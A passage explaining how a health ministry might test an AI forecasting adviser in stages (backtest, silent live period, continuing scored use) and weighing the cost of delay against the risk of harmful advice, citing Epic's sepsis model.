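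1. **Reject on old cases.** In the first week or two, the ministry runs a clean backtest and consistency checks. Leaks usually inflate scores, so a system that loses to the baseline even with their possible help is probably poor. A system that wins moves on, but nobody acts on its advice yet.
2. **Admit after a silent live period.** For about two months, the system makes sealed forecasts with short deadlines, and officials who take the decisions do not see them. The ministry registers the pass mark beforehand.
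3. **Keep or withdraw on the continuing record.** Officials now see the advice, and the ministry goes on scoring it, including the long questions registered in the silent period. It also registers the result that would lead it to withdraw the system, and keeps the baseline running so that officials have something to return to.

Suppose a system passes the silent period only if its 90 per cent interval rules out a Brier score more than 0.02 worse than the baseline's. With 250 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.15, a system that is truly worse by 0.02 has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while one that is truly better by 0.02 will almost always pass. A system exactly as good as the baseline passes about 68 per cent of the time, and the ministry loses little by rejecting it when it fails.

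Updates go through the same stages, but the ministry can keep using the old version meanwhile. If a new version arrives every four months and the silent period lasts two months, officials will be using the previous version half the time. The ministry could shorten the silent period for a small update if both versions give nearly the same forecasts on open questions. In a hospital, a system whose advice changes treatment also needs a randomised trial between the silent period and routine use.

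### What delay costs

Testing delays the use of a useful system as well as a harmful one. Suppose the ministry thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is useful, saving $100,000 a month, and a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, costing $300,000 a month. A two-month silent period forgoes expected savings of 0.8 × 2 × $100,000, or $160,000. Using the adviser immediately has an expected cost of 0.2 × $300,000, or $60,000, for every month before someone notices that it is harmful.

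If the silent period always catches a harmful system, it is worth the wait whenever officials would otherwise take more than about 2.7 months to notice the harm. If it catches only three quarters of harmful systems, the threshold rises to 3.6 months. Bad flu forecasts could easily go unnoticed for a whole winter, so the ministry should wait. Officials can spot most errors in a tool that summarises documents the same day, so a long silent period for that tool would do more harm than good.

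The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows that using a model before its record is complete and waiting for that record both have drawbacks. Hospitals had adopted it widely before anyone reported how many cases it missed at Michigan, but a national ban until the record was complete would have denied MetroHealth's patients faster antibiotics.

In an epidemic, two months of good advice could be worth far more than $160,000, but bad advice would also do more damage. The ministry could then shorten the silent period and at first use the adviser only for decisions it can reverse within days, such as where to send spare staff. It would need more results before using the adviser to help decide whether to cancel surgery across the region.
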